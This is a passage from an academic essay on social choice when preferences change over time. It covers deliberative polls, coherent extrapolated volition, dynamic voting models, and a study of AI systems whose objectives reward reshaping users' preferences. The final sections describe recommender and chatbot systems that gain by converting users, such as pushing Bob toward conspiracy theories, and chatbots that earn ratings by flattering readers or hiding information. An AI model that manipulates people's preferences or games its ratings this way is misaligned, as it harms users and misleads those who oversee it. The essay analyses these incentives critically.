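In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira suggests asking people at the time of the evaluation whether they would want themselves to make the same choice again. Only choices they confirm in this way would count as evidence of what is good for them. This test should exclude many of the lapses in the kidney study, and an addict's purchases if the addict regrets them. It helps less against manufactured approval, because if a year without cars has changed the minds of the fifteen, it has also changed which choices they would confirm.

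### Judging a change by how it came about

Another approach is to judge a change of mind by the process that produced it, whether or not people are pleased with the result. Elster did this when he dismissed adapted preferences for having irrelevant causes. The main candidate for a good process is deliberation. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) defines it as substantive, balanced and civil discussion, in which people hear a broad range of arguments and treat one another with respect.

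Even an ideal discussion would not justify every conclusion. As Scudder and Grillos point out, a nearly unanimous opinion in favour of taking away a minority's political rights would still violate democracy. But deliberation might improve what each person thinks, and might make the group's preferences easier to combine. Researchers have found the second effect easier to measure.

A group's preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in one left-to-right order in which everybody has a favourite and likes other options less the further they lie from it on either side. The preferences over hours of closure in the earlier example are single-peaked. The preferences in the war example aren't, in any order. Nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle of three options last, but each option in that example is some group's last choice.

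This property is enough to prevent a cycle. Suppose the order is end the war, carry on, escalate, so that nobody ranks carrying on last. In one possible cycle, majorities prefer ending the war to carrying on, carrying on to escalating, and escalating to ending the war. But anyone who prefers ending the war to carrying on must rank escalating last, since carrying on can't be last. The majority that prefers ending the war to carrying on therefore also prefers it to escalating, so there can't be a majority that prefers escalating to ending the war. The same reasoning rules out a cycle in the opposite direction.

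Discussion could produce this pattern without bringing anyone closer to agreement about the best policy. If the all-or-nothing citizens came to think of the options as larger and smaller amounts of fighting, they might still want to escalate but rank carrying on second. Carrying on would then beat both of the other options. List and colleagues call agreement about what the disagreement is about "meta-agreement". In their example, people discussing electricity come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, with coal at one end, wind at the other and natural gas in between.

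### What happened in nine Deliberative Polls

To test whether this happens, List and colleagues used nine Deliberative Polls in which participants had ranked options on thirteen issues, before the event and again at the end of the weekend. Each poll had between 132 and 343 participants. For each issue, they found the left-to-right order of the options that fitted the most people's rankings, and recorded the share of people it fitted. A share of 100 per cent means the group's preferences are fully single-peaked. The higher the share, the less likely a cycle is.

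| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average change in the share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Electricity policies in six Texas polls; sharing of tax revenue around New Haven | +14.1 |
| Moderate | Goals for electricity supply in three of the Texas polls | +11.6 |
| High | New Haven's airport; Australia's head of state; the British monarchy | −0.6 |

The biggest rise, from 52 to 80 per cent, was on whether the towns around New Haven should share tax revenue. The options ran from full local control to compulsory sharing, so there was an obvious order for people to discover. On the three issues that had already received a lot of attention, the share was high from the start, partly because each had only three options and a good fit is easier with fewer options. The researchers adjusted for this and found the same pattern.

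On average, participants' first choices became slightly more spread out, and they became more concentrated on only four of the thirteen issues. Participants' scores on factual questions rose by an average of 22 points out of 100. The share fitting a single order rose by about 15 points among those who knew most at the end, compared with 5 points among the rest.

This suggests that people were learning, not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked, although those who finished with high scores may have differed from the others in other ways. An experiment within the New Haven poll is evidence that the discussion itself had an effect. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half started with tax revenue. In both groups, most or all of the rise on tax revenue came in the part of the weekend when they discussed it.

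Discussion without such careful management may do harm. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated deliberation and let participants rank options as equal. Rational deliberation tended to bring groups closer to "single-plateaued" preferences, in which neighbouring options can tie for first place and majorities still form a coherent ranking. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences. Both results held whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement. The polls' trained moderators and balanced briefing papers may have limited such bias, and a public meeting in the last week of a campaign would probably have neither.

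Meta-agreement also disadvantages people who see an issue differently. Suppose the town's residents come to treat the main street question as a trade-off between convenience for drivers and quiet for walkers. One of the fifteen opposes closure because she thinks it unfair to the shopkeepers, an objection that scale can't represent. The votes may combine more coherently because the discussion has left out concerns like hers.

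### Truer, or only later?

The share of people who fit a common order doesn't show whether their new preferences are better than the old ones. Some of the changes were large. Before the Australian poll, 170 of the 330 people with a recorded first choice wanted a republic with a directly elected president. Afterwards 67 of 327 did, and 209 wanted parliament to appoint the president, which was the proposal in the coming referendum. If the participants were typical of the country, a government could cite a majority for either kind of republic, depending on whether it asked before or after the weekend.

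List and colleagues questioned people only before and just after they deliberated, so we can't tell from their figures how many still held their new views a month later. Knowing this would be useful, but it wouldn't settle which view has more authority. A participant who returns to her old opinion may have forgotten what she learned, or she may have recovered from the pressure of people who disagreed with her. Support for the Stockholm charge lasted for years, but its causes are still uncertain.

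James Fishkin, who devised the Deliberative Poll, argues in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical* (2025) that deliberation can deepen public judgement as well as reduce polarization. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues say that deliberation improves a person's attitude if the attitude moves closer to her "full-consideration" attitude, the one she would hold after unlimited reflection on unlimited information. They also discuss three ways a small group might distort its members' attitudes instead: by making them all alike, by pushing the group towards an extreme, or by letting some members dominate the rest.

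Nobody can observe a full-consideration attitude, so the evidence for improvement has to be indirect. The idea of improvement is clearest when people learn facts. If the briefing papers raise the shopkeeper's estimate of trade, her new ranking is more accurate by a standard she already had. But if an afternoon with some keen walkers makes her love quiet streets for their own sake, each ranking is supported only by the standard she held at the time. It then seems safe to say only that her new ranking came later, not that it is an improvement, unless some values are better than others regardless of who holds them.

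It is also doubtful that everyone already has a full-consideration attitude. The economist Robert Sugden objects to the idea that each of us has an inner rational agent with stable preferences, surrounded by a shell of errors. Sunstein replies that in many ordinary cases people have a settled aim and miss it through bias or lack of information. Both seem right about some cases. In one of the Texas polls, only 149 of the 232 participants had a recorded first choice among the electricity policies before the weekend, and 224 had one afterwards. Many of the 83 without one beforehand may have had no favourite for the discussion to uncover.

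Even where people have settled aims, somebody has to decide what counts as an error. Pettigrew gives the example of a worker who pays £140 a month into her pension rather than £200, because she cares little about the retired person she will become. Some theorists would call that attitude irrational and correct it before asking what she really wants, while others would see it as part of what she wants. Pettigrew thinks a government should nearly always use the person's own standard of rationality. On that view, two people who reflect perfectly on the same facts may still reach different conclusions.

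### Acting on what people would come to want

If people's considered preferences have more authority than their present ones, a decision-maker might try to work them out in advance. Keswani and colleagues mention a modest version for kidney allocation. When someone's preferences are not yet well formed, researchers could keep showing her cases until she settles on preferences herself, and then have the computer follow those.

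The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a far more ambitious version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted a goal for an extremely powerful AI that would not simply be its makers' own values. He argues that if you want a diamond and choose box A because you wrongly believe the diamond is in it, then in a sense you want box B, where the diamond actually is. Yudkowsky extends this idea to everything that people might get wrong. The AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes converged.

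This goes well beyond correcting errors of fact. Being more the person you wish you were means applying your preferences about your own preferences, and growing up further together means imagining a history that never happened. That is a problem because the fifteen come to prefer whichever street they live with, so what they would want after growing up further depends on which street they grew up with. More generally, an adviser who wanted to make someone wiser might send her to study probability theory or to church, and she might end up content with either outlook.

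In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes the AI's task as superposing "the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". A reflective equilibrium is a state in which someone's principles and particular judgements no longer conflict. The AI would consider all the equilibria that people might reach and adopt whatever had the most coherent support among them, so Yudkowsky doesn't need to assume that everyone would reach a single equilibrium.

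But superposing the possibilities requires deciding how much each one counts. Suppose the street is closed in a share *p* of the histories we imagine for the town. The fifteen favour closure in those histories and the open street in the rest. On average, 45 + 15*p* voters then support closure, which is more than half of the hundred only if *p* is greater than one third. We can't work out what *p* should be from the residents' present preferences. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this difficulty, because his definition takes into account how people would want the AI to extrapolate their wishes. But the fifteen might also want a different extrapolation after a year with cars than after a year without them.

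People's wishes may also fail to converge. The 40 constant opponents of closure might go on opposing it however much they learned, and the 45 constant supporters might be just as firm. Acting only where people agree protects each side from the other, but it means doing nothing about the questions on which people most need a decision. Doing nothing also favours one side, because in the town it leaves the street open, which keeps the 15 in favour of cars.

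Suppose the forecast was perfect and everyone's extrapolated wishes agreed. If the town votes today for the open street and an official closes it because wiser residents would want it closed, the town still lacks popular control over the street, because it doesn't get what it now wants. The wiser residents aren't in control either, since they don't exist and can't complain or dismiss the official. Yudkowsky is aware of the danger of acting for others. He describes himself as strongly individualistic and says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. A real weekend of discussion is slower than a forecast and reaches fewer people, but those who take part can think it over afterward and vote against what everyone expected them to conclude.

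## Do the usual rules for voting still hold when each choice alters the next preferences?

Even if the town discusses its street carefully, it will have to decide again next year, and by then this year's decision may have changed what the voters want. The usual arguments for majority rule and the Pareto condition take preferences as given, so they don't establish whether a rule that works well once will work well when each decision helps shape the voters' next preferences.

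Parkes and Procaccia (2013) model this situation in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*. Their main example is MoveOn, an American advocacy group with more than five million members, which campaigns for one cause after another. Each campaign usually changes members' opinions, and so affects which cause they want next.

### A vote that repeats

The model is a Markov decision process. In each round there is a current state, somebody takes an action, and the action brings a reward and sets the chances of each possible next state. Parkes and Procaccia let the state *s* be the group's current preference profile and the action *a* be the option the group picks. Each member's ranking then changes or stays the same, with probabilities that depend only on that member's old ranking and the option picked. Members change independently of one another, so the probability of reaching a new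 profile *s*′ is the product of their separate probabilities:

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = ∏ᵢ *P*ᵢ(*s*′ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *a*).

A policy is a fixed plan that gives an action for every state. Here the states are profiles and the actions are options, so a policy gives an option for every profile, which makes it a social choice function. Parkes and Procaccia can therefore apply the standard conditions of social choice theory to policies. As in Arrow's work, the profiles are preferences that the same people might have had, but in this model people may also come to have them later.

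To compare policies, the model needs a reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for picking *a* when the profile is *s*. It also needs a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward next year counts nine tenths as much as the same reward now, and a reward the year after counts 0.81 as much. The value of a profile under the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

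*V*(*s*) = maxₐ [*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₛ′ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)].

Each option's total is its immediate reward plus the average value of the profiles that might follow, discounted by one round. The value of the current profile is the highest of these totals.

Suppose the town's reward each year is the number of voters who get the option they currently prefer. With γ at 0.9, leaving the street open is worth 55 a year for ever, or 55/(1 − 0.9) = 550. Closing it brings 45 this year and 60 in every later year, which is worth 45 + 0.9 × 600 = 585. The best policy therefore closes the street against the majority's wishes this year, then matches the majority's preference every year after that. If γ were below two thirds, leaving the street open would be better. The totals do not reflect that closure leaves the same forty people on the losing side every year.

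Whoever designs the policy chooses the reward. One of Parkes and Procaccia's examples gives a reward whenever the group picks a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Another gives a reward whenever the group picks the designer's own favourite, which could give the designer a reason to steer members' opinions. Without other restrictions, the best policy for the second reward would ignore the members. Parkes and Procaccia therefore look for the best policy among those that satisfy conditions such as Pareto.

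### Finding the best policy

The search is difficult because there are so many profiles. With *m* options there are *m*! possible rankings, so *n* members can have (*m*!)ⁿ different profiles. For the town's 100 voters and two options, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A third option would raise it to 6¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁷⁷.

Parkes and Procaccia reduce the number of cases by sorting members into types. Members of the same type respond to decisions with the same probabilities, so we only need to know how many members of each type hold each ranking. The town has three types: 45 constant supporters, 40 constant opponents and 15 who can change. Any number of members of each type, from none to all, might favour closure, which gives 46 × 41 × 16 = 30,176 cases.

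Parkes and Procaccia prove that if the numbers of options and types are small and fixed, and the reward treats all members alike, the time needed to find the best policy grows only as a fixed power of the number of members. This remains true if the policy must satisfy the Pareto condition, or must pick the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Each condition limits which options the group may pick at a given profile, regardless of what it would pick at others. A computer can therefore rule out the forbidden options at each profile and find the best policy that uses only the remaining ones.

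Other conditions connect the decisions at different profiles. One is that no member may be a dictator, meaning someone who gets her first choice at every profile. Parkes and Procaccia found a method for this condition too, though the resulting policy may be best only for a particular starting profile. They left open whether similar methods exist for requirements like those in May's theorem on majority rule, such as treating all voters alike.

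Conditions of this second sort can also fail to serve their purpose when only some profiles will ever occur. In the full version of their article, Parkes and Procaccia note that a policy can avoid having a dictator and still give one member her favourite at every profile the group can reach. In the town, the 45 constant supporters will never turn against closure. A policy could avoid making one of them a dictator by overruling her only at a profile where she opposes closure, and she would still get her way at every profile that actually arises.

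If the town must choose the Condorcet winner, it has nothing left to optimise. With two options and no tie, the Condorcet winner is the majority's choice, so the street stays open forever and the town gets 550 instead of 585. The town still has to judge whether majority rule is worth the loss of 35.

### Populations for which ordinary rules are best

That loss depends on how voters respond to decisions. Boutilier and Procaccia's *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability* describes populations for which some familiar voting rules are the best possible policy. It starts from an idea that goes back to Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), that a group should pick the option closest to being everyone's first choice.

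Measuring closeness requires a distance between rankings. If every change to a ballot counts as 1, however large, the closest option is the one that the most voters already rank first, which is the plurality winner. The Borda rule for three options gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. It picks the closest option when the distance is 2 for each voter who ranks the option second and 4 for each who ranks it third.

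Boutilier and Procaccia then construct a Markov decision process to match the distance. The reward in each round is the number of members who rank the chosen option first. When the group picks *x*, a member who doesn't rank *x* first either moves to her nearest ranking with *x* on top or keeps her old one. Until she moves, the group misses one point of reward per round. For a member at distance *d*, the probability of moving is

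*p* = (1/γ) × (1/*d* − (1 − γ)),

which makes her expected discounted cost to the group exactly *d*. Sticking with *x* is then worth *n*/(1 − γ), the value of being unanimous for ever, minus the sum of the members' distances. The best option is therefore the one with the smallest total distance. Boutilier and Procaccia prove that a voting rule always picks an option closest to unanimity if and only if it is a best policy for this process. The proof requires γ to be greater than 1 − 1/*D*, where *D* is the largest distance between any two rankings.

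Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C third, and two rank B first, C second and A third. When γ is 0.9, permanent unanimity among five people is worth 50.

| Rule | Chance that a member comes round in each round | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100 per cent | 50 − 2 = 48 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Borda | 44 per cent if she ranks the winner second, 17 per cent if third | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 6 = 44 |

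If everyone comes to support the winner after one round, the group should pick A. But if people who rank an option last take longer to accept it, the group should pick B, even though a majority prefers A.

The same contrast appears in the town. If all its voters would come to support whatever the council did, the open street would be worth 1,000 − 45 = 955 and closure 1,000 − 55 = 945, so majority rule would pick the better option. But 85 of the voters never change, and closure came out ahead for all 100 together. The ballots and the reward are the same in both calculations, so a council can't tell from the ballots alone whether majority rule is the best policy.

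Boutilier and Procaccia chose the probabilities to fit the rules, so their theorem is not evidence that real voters behave this way. They call their results a proof of concept. But the theorem lets us ask what kind of voters would make a given rule a good one, at least with this reward. In all of the populations, people's preferences move only towards the winner, so none includes anyone like the diner who tires of last night's restaurant.

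### Should a unanimous group get its way?

Even a group that gave up majority rule might want to keep the Pareto condition, which protects only unanimous preferences. Parkes and Procaccia require each individual choice to satisfy it. If MoveOn's members all preferred one cause and the organisation backed another, the members "would be outraged".

*Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, by Kshitij Kulkarni and Sven Neth, uses a similar process but drops this requirement and applies the Pareto condition to the reward instead. If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, picking *x* must bring the higher immediate reward, but the best policy may still pick *y* because of what happens afterwards.

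Imagine a choir that chooses its music each term. Option *x* is the songs it already knows, which every member rates at 2, and option *y* is a difficult modern piece, which every member rates at 1. If the choir sings *x*, its members will grow sick of singing, and whatever they sing later will be worth 0 to them. If it sings *y*, they will come to love difficult music and rate every later term at 10. With γ at 0.9, and counting the value to one member,

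value of *x* = 2 + 0.9 × 0/(1 − 0.9) = 2

value of *y* = 1 + 0.9 × 10/(1 − 0.9) = 91.

Kulkarni and Neth would have the choir sing *y*, even though everyone currently prefers *x*. Parkes and Procaccia's condition would require *x* and leave the choir with a value of 2. The discount factor γ hardly matters here, since *y* wins whenever γ is above 1/11.

Whether *y* goes against the members' wishes depends on what their ratings cover. If the 2 and the 1 concern only the coming term, nobody has asked the members which future they would prefer. Suppose they hear the forecast, believe it and judge each later term by how they will feel at the time. Then they all prefer the course of events that begins with *y*, and the Pareto condition would favour *y* if we applied it to courses of events instead of single choices. This use of the condition would not be unusual, since the options in welfare economics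 are already different states of a society, such as distributions of income and labour, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For members like these, a Pareto condition on each separate choice seems too strong, because it would stop the choir from doing what everyone wants on reflection.

But the members might understand the forecast and still prefer *x*. Ninety of the 91 points for *y* depend on a love of difficult music that they don't yet have and may not want. If they judge every later term by their present tastes, and the choir repeats its initial choice each term, *x* is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and *y* is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

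| How members judge later terms | Course that begins with *x* | Course that begins with *y* |
|---|---|---|
| By their tastes at the time | 2 | 91 |
| By their present tastes | 20 | 10 |

In the second row the members unanimously prefer *x* when they consider the whole future. A planner who chose *y* anyway would be relying on preferences that only the choice of *y* would create. The members could also take a weighted average of the two rows, along the lines of Pettigrew's proposal, and *y* would then win unless their present tastes had at least about 90 per cent of the weight. But the members should choose the weights themselves, and Kulkarni and Neth's criterion fixes them in advance by counting the later tastes in full.

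The forecast could also be wrong. Suppose *y* leads to the good future with probability *p*, and otherwise to one as bad as the future after *x*. Then *y* is worth 1 + 90*p*, which is more than 2 if *p* exceeds 1/90. A planner who maximised this total would overrule a unanimous choir for a 2 per cent chance that its members would come to love what they now like less. A sufficiently favourable forecast could justify almost any choice in this way.

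Kulkarni and Neth accept that the Pareto condition on choices may be compelling in some settings, such as a series of votes, but reject it when the aim is to maximise long-run welfare. This concession is important for groups that govern themselves, such as a choir or a town. It seems reasonable for such a group to hear the forecast first and then vote on courses of events. If everyone still prefers *x*, a planner who imposes *y* takes the decision away from them.

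### Adding up rewards over time

Kulkarni and Neth also try to say which policies are best in general. Members in their model have utilities, not just rankings, and the reward must meet four conditions. The first is the Pareto condition. Under the second, how two options compare depends only on the utilities members give them. Under the third, it makes no difference which member has which utilities. Under the fourth, adding a constant to any one member's utilities, or multiplying everyone's by the same positive number, doesn't change how the reward ranks the options, so the reward can depend on how much each member gains or loses, but not on who is better off to begin with.

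Adapting a theorem of Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers from 1977, Kulkarni and Neth prove that a reward meets all four conditions exactly when it ranks the options at each profile by the sum of everyone's utilities. If the value of a policy also obeys the Bellman equation, they conclude, the best policies are those that maximise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ *f*(Σᵢ *U*ᵢᵗ(*a*ₜ)).

Here *U*ᵢᵗ(*a*ₜ) is the utility member *i* assigns at time *t* to the option the group picks then, and *f* is any increasing function of the sum. They call such policies long-run quasi-utilitarian and propose this as a reasonable standard for groups whose preferences change.

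The choice of *f* makes no difference in a single round, because a higher sum always gets a higher reward, but it can matter over several rounds. For example, one path might give sums of 0 and then 9, and another 4 and then 4. Without discounting, the first path has the higher total reward, 9 to 8, if *f* leaves the sums unchanged. If *f* takes square roots, the steadier path has the higher total, 4 to 3. Two long-run quasi-utilitarian policies can therefore lead to different choices.

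The argument also has a gap, because the four conditions concern how the reward ranks options within each profile and don't imply that the same *f* applies to all profiles. Suppose we subtract 10 per member from every reward in the choir's later, enthusiastic state. This doesn't change the order of the options within that state, so the reward still meets all four conditions. But *y* is now worth 1 and *x* is still worth 2, so the best policy picks *x*. To get 91, we must also assume that a 10 from the transformed singers is comparable with a 2 from the present ones. Pettigrew faced the same problem in comparing a person's earlier and later utilities.

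### What the planner has to know

All these calculations assume that the probabilities of change are known. Parkes and Procaccia suggest that machine learning or methods from marketing and psychology might supply them, and argue that even a rough division of members into a few types would improve on current practice. But Boutilier and Procaccia warn that the probabilities may be "difficult, or even impossible" to obtain.

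A small error in the forecast can reverse the town's decision. If *k* voters favour closure after the first year, closing the street is worth 45 + 9*k*, which exceeds 550 only if *k* is at least 57. Closure is therefore the better choice if 12 of the fifteen come round, but not if only 11 do. Stockholm's planners would have found such a forecast hard to make, since even researchers who know how the trial turned out can't say for certain why opinion changed.

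The planner also needs to know what people want now, but sees only what they report. Parkes and Procaccia set this problem aside, because theorists have long known that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Repeated voting may give them more reason to do so. If one of the 45 supporters of closure knew that the council would try it only when at least 56 people voted for an open street, she could get the trial by voting for the open street herself, raising its total from 55 to 56.

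The model also assumes that only present rankings affect what happens next. If two voters of the same type both prefer the open street, the model gives them the same chance of coming to favour closure, even if one has never tried it and the other tried it and disliked it. The second voter seems less likely to come to favour it. Parkes and Procaccia point out that one could include past events in the state. But the group might then decide differently at two identical profiles with different histories, so its policy would no longer be a social choice function, and theorists would have to adapt the usual conditions.

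In the model, members' preferences change independently of each other once the group has decided, so nobody persuades anybody else. The model therefore leaves out the influence of parties and newspapers in Stockholm, and of the discussions at a Deliberative Poll. The set of members is also fixed. Parkes and Procaccia think this does little harm in a group as large as MoveOn, where the mix of types stays much the same as people come and go.

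They find it harder to defend the assumption that the options never change, and suggest treating the options as broad issues that last for decades while particular campaigns come and go. That would not help with decisions that use up an option. Elkind and colleagues describe models of repeated voting in which a group can carry out each project only once, so every choice shortens the list for later rounds. To represent a choice like felling the lime trees on the main street, the model's state would have to record whether the trees were still standing as well as what the residents wanted.

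## Can a decision-maker serve changing preferences without a reason to reshape them?

The planner who closed the street scored 585 instead of 550 because fifteen voters changed their minds. Anyone scored on satisfying preferences can earn points by giving people what they want or by changing what they want, and the total doesn't show which happened. A council that used such a score would have a reason to reshape its voters' preferences even if no councillor wanted to manipulate anyone.

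Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine whether a better way of scoring could remove a planner's reason to reshape preferences. They wrote about AI systems that serve one person, such as chatbots and the recommender systems that choose what people see online, but their reasoning applies to any planner.

### Several ratings for the same event

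The model is a Markov decision process that includes a person's state of mind *θ* as well as the state of the world *s*. The state of mind covers whatever affects the person's judgements, including beliefs, moods and preferences. An action *a* can change both states, and the model gives the probability *P*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) of each result. Each *θ* has its own reward function *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which gives the value the person would put, in that state of mind, on taking action *a* in state *s* and reaching *s*′.

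In Parkes and Procaccia's model, each choice has a single reward, which depends on the preference profile at the time. Here, every state of mind has a rating for every step, including steps taken while the person is in a different state. The same event can therefore have several values, and someone has to decide which to count.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next round, and doing nothing lets him return to his original outlook.

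| Bob's state of mind | Rating for showing him the theories | Rating for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The best policy by Bob's original preferences is never to show him the theories, even if he has come to believe them, while his later preferences favor always showing them. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best by every preference the person could come to have, as is true here.

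To choose a policy anyway, the planner needs an objective, a rule that gives each possible course of events a single total. Choosing an objective turns the model back into an ordinary Markov decision process, so the disputed value judgement lies in that choice. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Besides Bob, they consider Derek, a character adapted from Parfit, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy. Derek won't pursue this ambition unless his AI assistant encourages him, and if he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life. The table assumes both men start with their original preferences.

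| How the planner judges events | Show Bob the theories? | Encourage Derek? |
|---|---|---|
| By the preferences held at each moment | Yes | No |
| By the final preferences | Yes | Yes, until the last round |
| By the initial preferences | No | Yes |
| By the preferences that would have developed without interference | No | Yes |
| By the preferences held at each moment, with interference forbidden | No | No |
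| By present preferences, looking one round ahead | No | Yes |
| By one privileged standard | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard |
| By whether every reachable preference prefers the result to inaction | No | No |

### Present, final and initial preferences

The first objective scores each round by the preferences Bob has during it, on the grounds that he is the one living through it. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because he doesn't yet want it, and every later one scores +100. Over *n* rounds, influence scores −100 + 100(*n* − 1) and doing nothing scores 10*n*. Doing nothing scores higher over two rounds (20 to 0), but influence scores higher over three (100 to 30), and its lead grows with each additional round.

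Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible states of mind, where the change is certain and irreversible. If the change would raise the person's long-run average satisfaction above the best available without it, a planner who looks far enough ahead will always cause it. The town's planner, who closed the street for the sake of later years, was in much the same position.

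Someone might object that Bob's −100 must be wrong because, if he really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should rate the first step lower the more rounds there are to come. But the later Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and the two would keep making their ratings more extreme forever.

Adding up the satisfaction people feel at each moment can even favour an act that they would reject in every state of mind. Suppose a woman at first rates the planner doing nothing at 5 and the planner influencing her at 0. Once the planner has influenced her, she rates them at 25 and 20, so she still prefers doing nothing by 5 points. Yet over three rounds, doing nothing totals 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

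Carroll and colleagues think the planner should respect a preference that the person affected would hold in either case. But in a similar case, Pettigrew's diner seemed clearly right to choose the pill that made her love both desserts. The diner chooses for herself, which may explain the difference. Adding the ratings also assumes that those from before and after the change share a scale.

The second objective scores outcomes by the preferences a person ends up with, since people often understand their choices better in hindsight. This gives the planner even more reason to interfere. With one round left, showing Bob a conspiracy theory scores 100 by the preferences it produces, while doing nothing scores 10. The best policy for Derek is to encourage him until the last round and then stop, so that his old ambition returns and he judges his unhappy time as a poet by it. Carroll and colleagues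 see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots. People rate answers after reading them, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by flattering readers or hiding information from them.

The third objective uses only the preferences a person starts with, because there seems to be no reason to change later preferences if they don't count. This protects Bob if he starts with his original outlook, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system has a reason to keep him one and to convert him again whenever he has second thoughts. Asking him every year what he wants may not help, because he may just repeat the preferences the system has kept in place. Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking video game in which doing a task makes a player like it more. A robot partner that served the player's original taste for delivering plates would have a reason to stop him from ever picking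 up an onion, since handling onions would make him like that task more.

This objective can also lead the assistant to change preferences. Derek's initial preferences favour a poet's life, so the assistant would push him into it and keep him there, even though he would then value that life at −10 a round. Carroll and colleagues count this as a failure, though they present such verdicts as their own judgement. This verdict is debatable, since Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and his later unhappiness doesn't fully undermine his reason for wanting it.

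### Leaving preferences alone

Two more objectives use the preferences a person would have developed without the planner. One evaluates each round by those preferences, which lets people change at their own pace instead of holding them to what they wanted at the start. But Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so this objective also favours pushing him into a life he would dislike.

The other objective is again based on felt satisfaction but forbids any policy that would change how preferences develop. This removes the planner's reason to reshape people, but it also rules out most teaching and therapy, where changing people is much of the point, and it would stop the council from trying closure for even a year.

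Planning only one round ahead seems simpler, but it doesn't reliably achieve the same result. A planner who ignores the future can't aim to benefit from changed preferences, but may still change them for an immediate gain. Bob is safe at first because the first theory carries a 100-point penalty, but Derek isn't, because a step towards the poet's life appeals to him now. Similarly, a misleading headline attracts clicks immediately but leaves readers disillusioned later, and only a planner who looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

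It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, based on how long it predicted people would keep watching in that session. If engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on its own results, and its predictions are good enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

### A privileged standard or a veto

A planner could instead judge everything by one standard, such as what people would want if they were free of bias. Yudkowsky's extrapolated wishes are a standard of this kind. The objective works if the standard is right, but finding the right standard is the problem the planner started with. Even with the right standard, the planner may have to change a person's actual preferences to satisfy it, as happens if the standard is Derek's ambition.

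Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids the choice. A policy passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the planner picks one that can't be improved under one preference without becoming worse under another. In their example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and would come to prefer whichever career they entered. But Taylor now, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all think either career is better than staying stuck, so the planner may encourage either one.

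Few cases are this convenient. Bob originally prefers doing nothing to any conspiracy theory, so only doing nothing passes the test. The same test would keep the town's street open to cars, because the fifteen prefer it open until they have lived without cars.

### Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either invites unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their best argument is a second story with the same ratings and chances of change as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want it to. Once she has more energy, she is glad of the nudge and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would protect Bob and nudge Diana. No objective that uses only the ratings and the chances of change can do both, because those are the same in both cases.

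This shows that the ratings leave out something important, as Carroll and colleagues accept, because their model has no direct way to record whether people want to be influenced. A planner might still be able to find this out. Diana, for example, may have signed up for the trainer because she knows what she is like when tired. A weighted average in the spirit of Pettigrew's, which is not among the eight, could use this information. Suppose Bob's original ratings have weight *w* and his later ones 1 − *w*, whichever preferences he ends up with. Influence is then worth −100*w* + 100(1 − *w*) = 100 − 200*w* a round, and doing nothing is worth 10*w* − 100(1 − *w*) = 110*w* − 100. The system should leave him alone if *w* is above 20/31, or about 0.65, but Diana could give her tired self less weight than that.

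The examples are also deliberately simple, and each shows that an objective can fail, not how often it would. Felt satisfaction is a reasonable guide for a planner who can't change what people want, but it becomes riskier as the planner gains more influence over their preferences.

### No interference compared with what?

Three of the eight objectives require the planner to know what would happen if it did nothing. For a personal assistant, that could mean the user's life without the assistant. For social media, researchers have compared a site's recommendations with posts in date order, another recommender system, random posts and no site at all. The amount of influence they find can depend on which baseline they choose. Carroll and colleagues admit that the baseline in their main example was somewhat arbitrary.

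A council can't switch itself off in this way, because the open street results from earlier decisions. If the street had been closed for years, the test that every reachable preference must pass would protect the closure instead. Treating inaction as neutral therefore favors whoever acted first.

### Limits on how people may change

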